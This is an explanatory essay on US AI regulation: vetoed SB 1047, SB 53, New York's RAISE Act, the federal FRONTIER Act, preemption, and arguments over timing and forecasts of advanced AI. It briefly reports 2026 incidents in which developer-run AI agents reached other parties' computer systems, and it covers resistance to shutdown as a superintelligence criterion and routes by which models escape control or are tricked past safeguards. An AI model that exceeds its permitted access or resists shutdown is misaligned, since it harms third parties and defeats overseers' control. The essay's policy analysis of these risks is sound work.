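# When AI Risks Justify Regulation: Timelines to Advanced AI and Concerns about Regulatory Capture

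## What is the dispute about, and what does a newcomer need to know?

Regulation of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means the legal duties that governments place, or propose to place, on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These duties add to ordinary law on matters such as fraud, injury and privacy. Pressure for them grew after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and state legislatures, the US Congress, the White House and the European Union have since debated them. As of December 2026, California has such a law in force, New York has one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Congress has passed no comprehensive law.

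Much of the dispute is about whether it is too early to write rules for dangers that mostly lie ahead. Some of it is about whether rules meant to protect the public would end up protecting the companies already in the lead. There is also the practical question of how a government can tell that a particular AI system is dangerous enough to the public to need special rules. These questions are separate, so someone can believe that the danger is near and still think that a given bill would mostly help OpenAI.

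### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, raised all three questions at once. The bill would have required developers of large AI models, and the firms that supply the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the work. Developers would also have had to be able to switch off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, gave cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction as examples of the harms, and described the bill's main instrument as a form of developer liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

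Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, arguing for early action: "Let's not wait for something bad to happen." The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed him. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. The veto was therefore a judgment on this bill and its evidence, and a poor precedent for opposing any rules at this stage. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, went further than Newsom and argued that safety advocates had spent their political capital on technologies that did not yet exist.

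It is harder to say who stood to gain from SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it. Newer companies and academics friendly to open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify) did too, and Leicht observed that concessions did little to soften their opposition. OpenAI's opposition suggests that the bill wasn't made for its benefit, but doesn't prove it, because a company can dislike a rule that would hurt its smaller rivals more. The bill's supporters also came under suspicion. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, and Leicht thought opponents could easily portray such groups as wanting to slow AI down for their own reasons.

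Newsom described the choice of which models to cover as one between judging a model by the cost and amount of computation behind it and judging the system by its "actual risks". He objected that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that the bill imposed strict standards on a large system even when it performed the most basic functions. He wanted the law to consider whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. Much of the difficulty is in measuring actual risk before a model's release, and he did not explain how a regulator would do that.

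### The vocabulary

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights using a great deal of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but training compute does not directly measure what a model can do or what harm might result.

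A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Lawmakers usually define frontier models by training compute, because a company could not tell whether a law covering "the most capable" models applied to it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* first defines a "foundation model" as one with a broad training data set, general output and the capacity to adapt to a wide range of tasks. Such a model legally becomes a frontier model once its training compute, including any later training by the developer, passes a fixed amount. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill from that year that later sections discuss most often, has nearly the same definition. Because the threshold stays the same until someone changes it, a model can legally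 remain a frontier model long after better ones have overtaken it.

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as matching human experts in most work. Two forecasters who name different years may have different levels in mind. Timelines matter for regulation because laws take a long time to pass and come into force. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, on December 19, 2025, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. She signed its final, amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That is more than a year after she first signed it, not counting the time the legislature needed. The delay will alarm someone who expects dangerous systems within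 two years, but not someone who expects them in thirty.

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. In the AI debate, the usual charge is that safety rules favour incumbents (established companies) over new entrants.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It is a major issue in the United States because the states acted first. Congress can displace all state law on a subject, or it can set a floor, which displaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate on this choice. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wanted one consistent national standard and warned that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses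 most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said of a proposed three-year preemption that "three years is a lifetime in AI," and defended the states as places to try different approaches.

### From disclosure to a ban

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another AI safety bill by the same senator. Between the two decisions, experts he had asked to study the matter issued a report. SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047. "Regulation" can mean very different things, so it helps to set them out from lightest to heaviest.

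Disclosure is the lightest form of regulation. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on how they apply national and international standards and industry practice. It also protects employees who reveal serious health and safety risks. New York's RAISE Act requires much the same document, which must cover how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it responds. Under both laws, the company writes its own framework. Both laws also back this duty with civil penalties, up to one million dollars for a first violation in New York, which gives the published commitments some legal force.

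Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the government when something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, developers send these reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. The RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to report, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In the New York State Senate's text, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so developers would have to report a theft even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

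In an independent evaluation, an outside body checks the developer's work. The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Large developers would undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organization to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a far more ambitious task than an audit. The Department of Commerce would license these organizations, not the models themselves.

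Liability makes a developer pay for harm, usually after the fact. It spares the government from specifying every precaution in advance, but it works only if a court can trace the harm to a party with the money to pay. SB 1047 contained a version of it. The RAISE Act leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general and gives private citizens no new right to sue. Several federal proposals would create such a right. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm analysis, the CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act would let plaintiffs sue the developers and operators of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) over hacking incidents.

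Under licensing before release, a developer needs the government's permission to put a model on the market. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, a column from autumn 2023, illustrated the critics' objection by comparing this to requiring a government licence for every buyer of a newly invented hammer, when the state could simply punish assault. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. This comes close to licensing, but a full licence would also let the government refuse to allow the release.

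The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model by emergency order after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Unlike a licensing system, which requires developers to show that a model is safe before they go ahead, the Act would put the burden on the government to show danger.

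The most restrictive option is a ban, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would bar companies from releasing a superintelligent system and halt work on advanced AI until a new federal agency was in place to protect the public from the risks. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

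Critics may call AI regulation premature or captured by industry, but either criticism can be true of one form of regulation and false of another. A licensing office has to know which test results mean that a model is safe. An office that collects incident reports doesn't need to know this, and the reports may eventually provide that knowledge. A person can therefore consistently believe that licensing is premature and incident reporting is overdue. The risk of capture also depends on the form of regulation. A licensing requirement can keep a new company out of the market entirely, while a duty to publish information that falls mainly on large companies is unlikely to do so.

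Agreement among opponents doesn't resolve this either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September 2026 that both the large developers and the safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party audits. Their support could mean the measures are sensible, cheap for incumbents, or both. If a light federal rule also preempts state law, its main effect may be to remove heavier state rules.

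### The laws so far

The table gives the laws and bills that matter most for the rest of the dispute.

| Measure | Dates | What it does or would do | Standing in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Passed in 2024 | Regulates AI broadly, with rules for general-purpose models | Law | Leicht |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Safeguards, a state board, developer liability | Never became law | Newsom |
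| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025 | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 1, 2026 | California Governor's Office |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 19, 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | Published frameworks and model reports, incident reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
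| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Disclosure, audits, verification, emergency orders, preemption | Bill; a rewrite is under way | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (federal) | Introduced September 2026 | Bars superintelligence, pauses advanced development | Bill | Crowell & Moring |

Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). On December 11, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to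 challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In a framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

None of this is a statute. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has consistently argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

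Congress took the matter up again on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The preemption covered state laws on how developers build models, but not rules on the use of AI. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills, and the frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Its targets include SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois.

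On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that turns this clause into a floor. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by December 1 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and she may go ahead without him. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

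## Why do critics say it is too early to regulate advanced AI?

The complaint that it is too early predates all of these bills. When Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in the mid-2010s that AI might one day wipe out humanity, some researchers who built AI systems answered that the danger was too distant for anyone to do useful work on it.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of this answer while working for Baidu, the Chinese search company. He had taught AI at Stanford University and built AI systems at Google. In an interview that Robohub's listing dates to February 2015, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might settle Mars in hundreds of years, and overpopulation might then be a pressing problem, he argued, but nobody could work on it productively now.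 He was still using the comparison at a conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

Ng gave his technical reasons in the full interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were shipping to software that would turn against people, and he was more worried about jobs. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had by then processed more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. The interviewer asked about the next 40 years and noted that Ng didn't answer.

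The Mars comparison is partly a forecast that advanced AI is far off, which can become outdated. It also claims that early work is wasted because nobody yet knows what the problem will look like, and that could be true even if advanced AI is much closer than expected. But the comparison assumes there will be plenty of warning. Mars would fill up slowly, so its settlers would have decades of census figures before crowding became dangerous. Much of the later argument is about whether the dangers of AI will be visible as early.

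A year later, a panel of seventeen experts from universities, company laboratories, law and economics supported the sceptics in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". It also agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general "would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ so much from one field to another. It expected each industry to need its own rules, just as the Food and Drug Administration already oversees medical software and the Federal Aviation Administration oversees drones. Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* endorsed this conclusion at a time when, by its own account, calls to regulate AI research were gaining ground.

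The panel did not oppose regulation as such. It wanted governments at every level to acquire technical expertise, since officials without any might block a promising product, or take the industry's word and approve a bad one. It also cited a comparison of privacy rules in the United States and four European countries. Strict, detailed rules in Spain and France had led companies to focus on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany combined vaguer goals with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, and companies there took more responsibility for privacy. The comparison supports one style of law over another, but it gives little support to having no law.

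The panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence also objected to general rules partly because, in 2016, every application took years of specialized research and the panel knew of no "general purpose" AI. That description is now outdated. Frontier models are general-purpose, and legislators can use a compute threshold to specify roughly which models they mean. The study also expected AI to advance gradually, without sudden jumps in technique, which would give society time to adapt. However, it added that small improvements in methods, computing power or data can occasionally produce game-changing applications.

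Musk took the opposite view at a meeting of US governors on July 15, 2017. He told them that AI was a rare case in which governments had to regulate before the harm occurred, because by the time they reacted it would be too late. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) reports that he contrasted AI with car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, none of which had put civilization itself at risk. A society can survive its first plane crashes and write the rules afterwards. He also argued that a company that stopped to check whether its system was safe would face shareholders asking why its rival was moving faster, so only a regulator could make all companies stop together.

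He told the governors that he had seen the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned, but he gave them little that they could check. A legislature that took his advice in 2017 would have had to decide which systems to cover and what to require of them with hardly any experience of the danger.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Ng and Musk each described half of a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his account of it. Society can still control a technology while it is young, but doesn't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes a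 shorter statement of the first half, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a new technology keeps changing, and its effects show only after people have put it into products, used it on a large scale and adjusted their lives to it. That same adjustment creates companies and customers who want the technology left alone. Americans, for example, put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started cleaning them up.

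People who think it is too early to regulate AI often emphasize how little is known about a technology early in its development. They are right about that, but it doesn't follow that regulators should wait. Regulators who wait learn more about the technology but become less able to control it, and which effect matters more depends on the technology.

According to the law article, four decades of environmental and safety regulation refute the strongest form of Collingridge's dilemma, which implies that society can never control a technological risk. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine gives off exhaust that chemists already understand. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where accidents are rare and hard to predict, because a limited number of competent organizations could build precaution into their equipment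 and training. They struggled where the mechanism of harm was itself new, where the harm depended heavily on how people and governments behaved, and where the technology was a diffuse and poorly defined set of capabilities.

AI has some of the features that make a technology hard to control. General-purpose models, for example, have about as wide a range of uses as anything ever built. But only a few companies train frontier models, so frontier AI resembles aviation more than cars, at least until a developer publishes a model's weights and loses control of the copies. Some of the harms that SB 1047's supporters feared are also familiar. An intrusion into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether a person or a program planned it, so people can understand some of AI's harms even if they don't understand AI in general.

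Genus and Stirling recount that Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep their options open, avoid depending on any one technology, and prefer choices whose errors they could later correct. He did not conclude that governments should do nothing. But critics of AI legislation would say that a statute fails his test of correctability, because legislators find it hard to fix their own mistakes.

### What an early law might get wrong

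About nine months after ChatGPT came out, the technology investor Elad Gil made a simple version of this case in *AI Regulation*. He wrote that people were demanding rules against misinformation, chemical attacks and AI-assisted hacking without giving tangible examples of AI making them more frequent or explaining why existing law fell short. He made exceptions for export controls on advanced chip technology and for incident reporting. Gil calls himself a short-term optimist and a long-term "doomer", and he wants regulation to begin when AI poses an actual existential risk. He doesn't explain how anyone would recognize that moment, or whether a government that started then would finish in time. As an investor, he has a financial interest in whether AI is regulated, as do the developers who ask for rules.

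*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), an article by a law professor, argues that general law can already handle AI. Courts can apply the ordinary rules on injury, contract and crime to a new machine, because "fraud is still fraud". Dickinson describes a recurring cycle, from the printing press through elevators and comic books to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. Legislators who write special rules have to guess where the technology is going. If they guess wrong, the error tends to stay, because agencies must go through so much procedure to change a rule that they often stop trying, a problem legal scholars call ossification.

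Ossification is a good reason to worry about writing detailed rules early, but it is also a reason to worry about starting late, because a process that takes years to revise a rule will probably take years to produce one. General law mostly works after someone has been injured. That is adequate for a person defamed by a chatbot, who can sue, but much less adequate for a catastrophe whose cost exceeds everything the defendant owns.

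*The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025), an opinion piece published in the National Law Review a week after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, warns mainly that rules based on current models will hold back safer designs that nobody has invented yet. It also argues that a law is very hard to remove once interest groups have formed to defend it, and that most states probably lack the expertise to write good technology law. It favors a federal approach that deals with demonstrable harms. As evidence, it cites a study which found that when polymer suppliers faced a surge in liability risk, innovation fell sharply among the downstream companies that used polymers to make medical implants. The study shows that a legal change can hurt firms it wasn't aimed at, but not that the timing was to blame, since the same change ten years later might have done the same damage.

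Early action also has political drawbacks. Leicht thinks that safety advocates risked losing credibility by raising alarms too early. To win support for strict rules, they had to describe a vivid threat, and AI-assisted pathogens were an appealing choice. Busy politicians remembered the scenario but forgot the caveats, so advocates lost credibility when evidence suggested that current models posed only a limited biological risk. The benefits of such a law are also hard to see, because voters don't notice a disaster that didn't happen, while companies have to deal with the paperwork immediately. Leicht would have spent the first years building AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, and pushed for binding rules only once the risks were more tangible.

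He accepts that this advice is less persuasive if danger arrives in jumps, without big warning shots first. Gil's position has the same weakness, because both arguments depend on a warning that comes early enough to act on. In 2024 another critic tried to show that such a warning would come.

### Ball's argument for waiting

Dean Ball is a policy analyst who later became the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, written while California's SB 1047 was still pending, Ball (2024) called the bill "simply premature". He wanted to wait until someone had demonstrated the potential for catastrophe more clearly, and said he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if that happened soon. He argued that lawmakers could then write a bill that addressed the actual danger. The evidence would probably also push the federal government to act, and he thought Washington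 was better suited to the job than California. He also disliked the precedent of regulating a new technology on almost entirely speculative grounds, because he expected many other new technologies in the coming decade.

Supporters and critics of SB 1047 agreed that the models available at the time were not the problem. Ball noted that the bill would not have applied to any of them, and most of its supporters were worried about later models. They argued that waiting for those models to prove dangerous would mean acting too late. Ball replied that this argument makes sense only if one believes that models will leap from harmless to catastrophic, that the dangerous models will be uncontrolled, and that governments will remain indifferent while this happens.

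He found the leap the easiest to believe. He used "catastrophic" to mean harm on the scale SB 1047 addressed, about $500 million in damage. A cyberattack's damage depends more on the target's size and value than on the attacker's skill, so a model that became just good enough to help might immediately enable a lot of harm. He was more doubtful about biology, because making a weapon takes equipment and many physical steps that a chatbot can't perform, but he granted that a model could give a motivated group meaningful help.

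Ball considered several ways a dangerous model could escape control. A frontier model might be open-source from the start, but he thought this highly unlikely because closed companies led the field, and the developer would have to spend billions of dollars on a model and then knowingly give it away despite the danger. Companies such as Meta and Mistral might instead copy a dangerous closed model and publish their version. Ball answered that they have investors and reputations to protect, and that Meta had tested its latest model for dangerous capabilities with some care. A malicious group might also train its own model, but Ball argued that few groups outside governments could afford to, and that a lawsuit from California's attorney general would not deter a hostile government.

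The remaining route is that closed developers fail to control their own models. Ball argued that a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, and OpenAI had already reported catching malicious users from China, Russia and Iran. A criminal would also have to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, which leaves a pattern the company can detect. He admitted that nobody had good statistics on how quickly companies notice such misuse.

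He did not believe governments would be indifferent, because they would have to do nothing for what he guessed would be 6 to 18 months while alarming models appeared. During the pandemic, the federal government had taken radical control of the economy and daily life within weeks. He wrote that it could use the Defense Production Act to seize every frontier laboratory's computers and intellectual property at once. California's legislature had also come close to passing SB 1047 without any evidence of catastrophic capability.

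### Are all three beliefs necessary?

Ball's argument is strong largely because three beliefs that must all be true are together less likely than any one of them. If the beliefs were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight.

But they aren't independent. A sudden leap makes it more likely that developers' safeguards will be out of date and that legislators will still be working on a bill. For the four routes out of control, the combined probability is higher than the probability of each one, because any one of them is enough. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 34 percent. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that "you need to believe them all" may be less demanding than it sounds.

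Supporters of early rules also do not need to assume a leap. Suppose that models improve steadily and everyone can see it. If serious harm becomes possible a year after the first convincing evidence of a dangerous capability, and a law takes two years to pass and come into force, the law still comes too late. What matters is the warning time between that evidence and serious harm, and the lead time between a rule's proposal and the date it can be enforced. A leap can make the warning time short, but so can poor testing, because a capability that no one has measured gives no warning however gradually it develops.

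A catastrophe seems to require some loss of control, since a model that only ever does what careful people want won't cause one. But Ball's list of routes is incomplete, or at least his answers are. For instance, thieves might steal the weights of a closed model, and the company cannot monitor how they use a copy on their own computers. His answer about monitoring also assumes that the danger comes from a customer, so it doesn't cover a system that causes trouble while its own developer is running it.

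Indifference is the least necessary of the three, because a government can be alarmed and still be slow, divided, or set on doing something else. Ball's own examples suggest this. The pandemic measures that impressed him came after the disease had begun to spread, so they show how fast a government moves once harm is under way. He also conceded that government had struggled with big, slow-moving problems such as the federal debt and immigration. This is awkward for Ball, because Congress may have no time to legislate if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, and may fail to solve the problem if the danger grows gradually.

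His fallback should also worry anyone who distrusts regulators. A government that panics without having prepared will use the most drastic powers it has, and seizing laboratories is a far heavier intervention than requiring them to publish a safety plan.

This reduces what supporters of SB 1047 have to show, though it doesn't make it a good bill. They need to believe only that control might fail somewhere and that the warning might come too late to pass a law in time. Estimates of how likely that is depend partly on forecasts. How likely it must be before a government should act depends on how much harm would come from regulating unnecessarily and how much from failing to regulate when it was needed.

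### What has happened since 2024

The evidence on the leap differs by type of harm. Tests in 2026 recorded a marked rise in models' cyberattack capabilities. That fits Ball's reasoning about why this capability might matter so much once it appeared. It also fits his expectation that evidence would come before catastrophe, since tests rather than a disaster revealed the change. But Ball had asked lawmakers to wait until the potential for catastrophic harm was more clearly demonstrated, and for cyberattacks that condition is much closer to being met than when he wrote.

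The evidence on biology differs from the evidence on cyber risk. A randomized trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI assistance on its primary outcome. Ball and Leicht would have predicted this kind of result, and it counts against claims made in 2023 that chatbots had already made biological weapons easy to produce. But a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and the participants used models from mid-2025, so the result can't settle what later models can do. A legislator who read the evidence on both risks could reasonably think it is time for rules on cyber risk and still want better data on biology.

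On control, the events of 2026 exposed the gap in Ball's list. In several incidents, AI agents run by their own developers reached computer systems belonging to others. This required neither an open-source release nor a malicious customer whose account the company could have closed. The incidents count as poor control by closed developers, which Ball had tried to rule out by pointing to the monitoring of users. They also matter for the choice of rule, because a requirement to test a model before release does not cover a system that its developer is already running in-house, while a duty to report incidents could.

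The evidence on whether governments are indifferent is mixed, but it partly supports Ball. In June 2026 the federal government suspended models made by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. This supports his claim that the federal government would act when it felt threatened and already had the means. California and New York had passed their own laws by then, so none of these governments was indifferent.

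However, the states were not especially fast. SB 53 came into force fifteen months after the veto of SB 1047, and the RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. Ball's range was six to eighteen months. Neither state would have been ready if the danger had arrived in six months, though California would have been ready if it had arrived in eighteen.

Congress has done worse by this measure. Ball expected evidence of danger to push the federal government towards a better law than California could write. By December 2026 the evidence on cyber risk had grown, but there was still no federal law. Much of the federal effort in those two years went into trying to override the state laws. Ball had considered that the government might ignore the danger, but not that it might pay close attention to AI and decide that the state rules were the problem.

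It is a major point in his favor that, as of December 2026, nobody had reported a harm from AI on the scale that SB 1047 named, even though California went without the bill. This counts against predictions that disaster would have happened by now, but it is weaker evidence against the view that disaster was merely possible. If a disaster had a one-in-ten chance of happening each year, two years would still pass without one about 81 percent of the time.

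### Ball's change of position

In 2025 Ball supported SB 53. He explained his views to the podcast host Robert Wiblin on September 24, five days before Newsom signed the bill. By then he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent and called AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. According to Wiblin's introduction, Ball backed the new bill because he was impressed by the new abilities of "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer.

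This is consistent with his 2024 statement that he would change his mind if the evidence changed. He went from finding the evidence insufficient to supporting a law in about a year, within the 6 to 18 months he had allowed for governments to respond. But the bill had changed along with the evidence. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, so we can't tell from his support for it whether he would have accepted SB 1047 in 2025.

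He still argued that it was too early to regulate. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told Wiblin, meaning that early choices narrow later ones. His example was open-source AI. If a handful of AI companies became vastly richer than everyone else, widely available open models might be an important check on their power, and a safety law written today could cripple those models. He accepted that open models might also turn out to be a terrible idea. Nor did he know whether AI companies would end up resembling utilities or Standard Oil, the monopoly that once dominated American oil refining. Until people know more, he said, governments can do small things but should not take "big ambitious steps".

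Wiblin summarizes the fear as getting locked in to the wrong problem, tools and institutions. Lawmakers might focus on AI systems that escape human control when the real problem is concentrated power. They might base legal duties on a model's training compute when the duties should apply to companies. They might also give the job of regulating to bodies that the industry then captures. Ball has also proposed private alternatives to a conventional regulator.

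The worry about tools is the easiest to check, because the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act both rely on training compute, and Ball expects such definitions to become outdated. If he is right, legislators will have to change a number or replace a definition. New York's experience suggests that this isn't always hard. The governor signed an amended RAISE Act about three months after the first version, although nobody had yet built a business around the original text. Creating the wrong institution is harder to undo, because an agency has staff, a budget and allies. Lock-in is therefore a much stronger objection to a new licensing office than to a reporting duty, and Ball's choice between the two California bills is consistent with this.

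Ball also defends reactive policymaking on principle. He told Wiblin that a democratic government is more or less meant to be reactive: the people have an impulse and the government responds. This is a plausible description of ordinary politics, where mistakes lead to complaints and complaints lead to corrections, but it assumes that the public will still be able to respond after the mistake. Ball had already limited the case for waiting in his 2024 essay, where he wrote that if radically new capabilities are coming soon, "we may well need a novel policy regime."

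## How much does the case for waiting depend on when advanced AI arrives?

Ball's exception for radically new capabilities makes the case for waiting depend partly on a forecast, and forecasters disagree by decades.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most mental work. The institute defines AGI more strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much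 to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. People who quote the 2050 figure tend to leave out this assumption. If we include the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, it becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s, based on a rough straight-line estimate between the panel's figures. The bar for AGI is also very high, since a system that could break into almost any computer network but couldn't do a tax lawyer's job would not count.

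The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones and expects them far sooner. One is the "automated coder", when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A later milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", when a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest in the group, gave this a 50 percent chance before 2029. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought it would probably happen in 2027.

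They changed their minds because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to staff and to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and estimated that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI to develop AI.

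Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said it did so because the data might help other developers move faster. The company was also preparing to go public, and a company in that position benefits from appearing to progress quickly, although its chief executive had recently called for the technology to slow down.

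The AI Futures Project's preferred forecasting method, explained in its August update, starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of about 20 for the automated coder. For the uplift minus one to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

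A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting the forecast from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 delays the automated coder by about a year. Keeping the uplift at 2 but lengthening the doubling time to ten months delays it by nearly two years. Kokotajlo's figure of five months comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who the forecasters think probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

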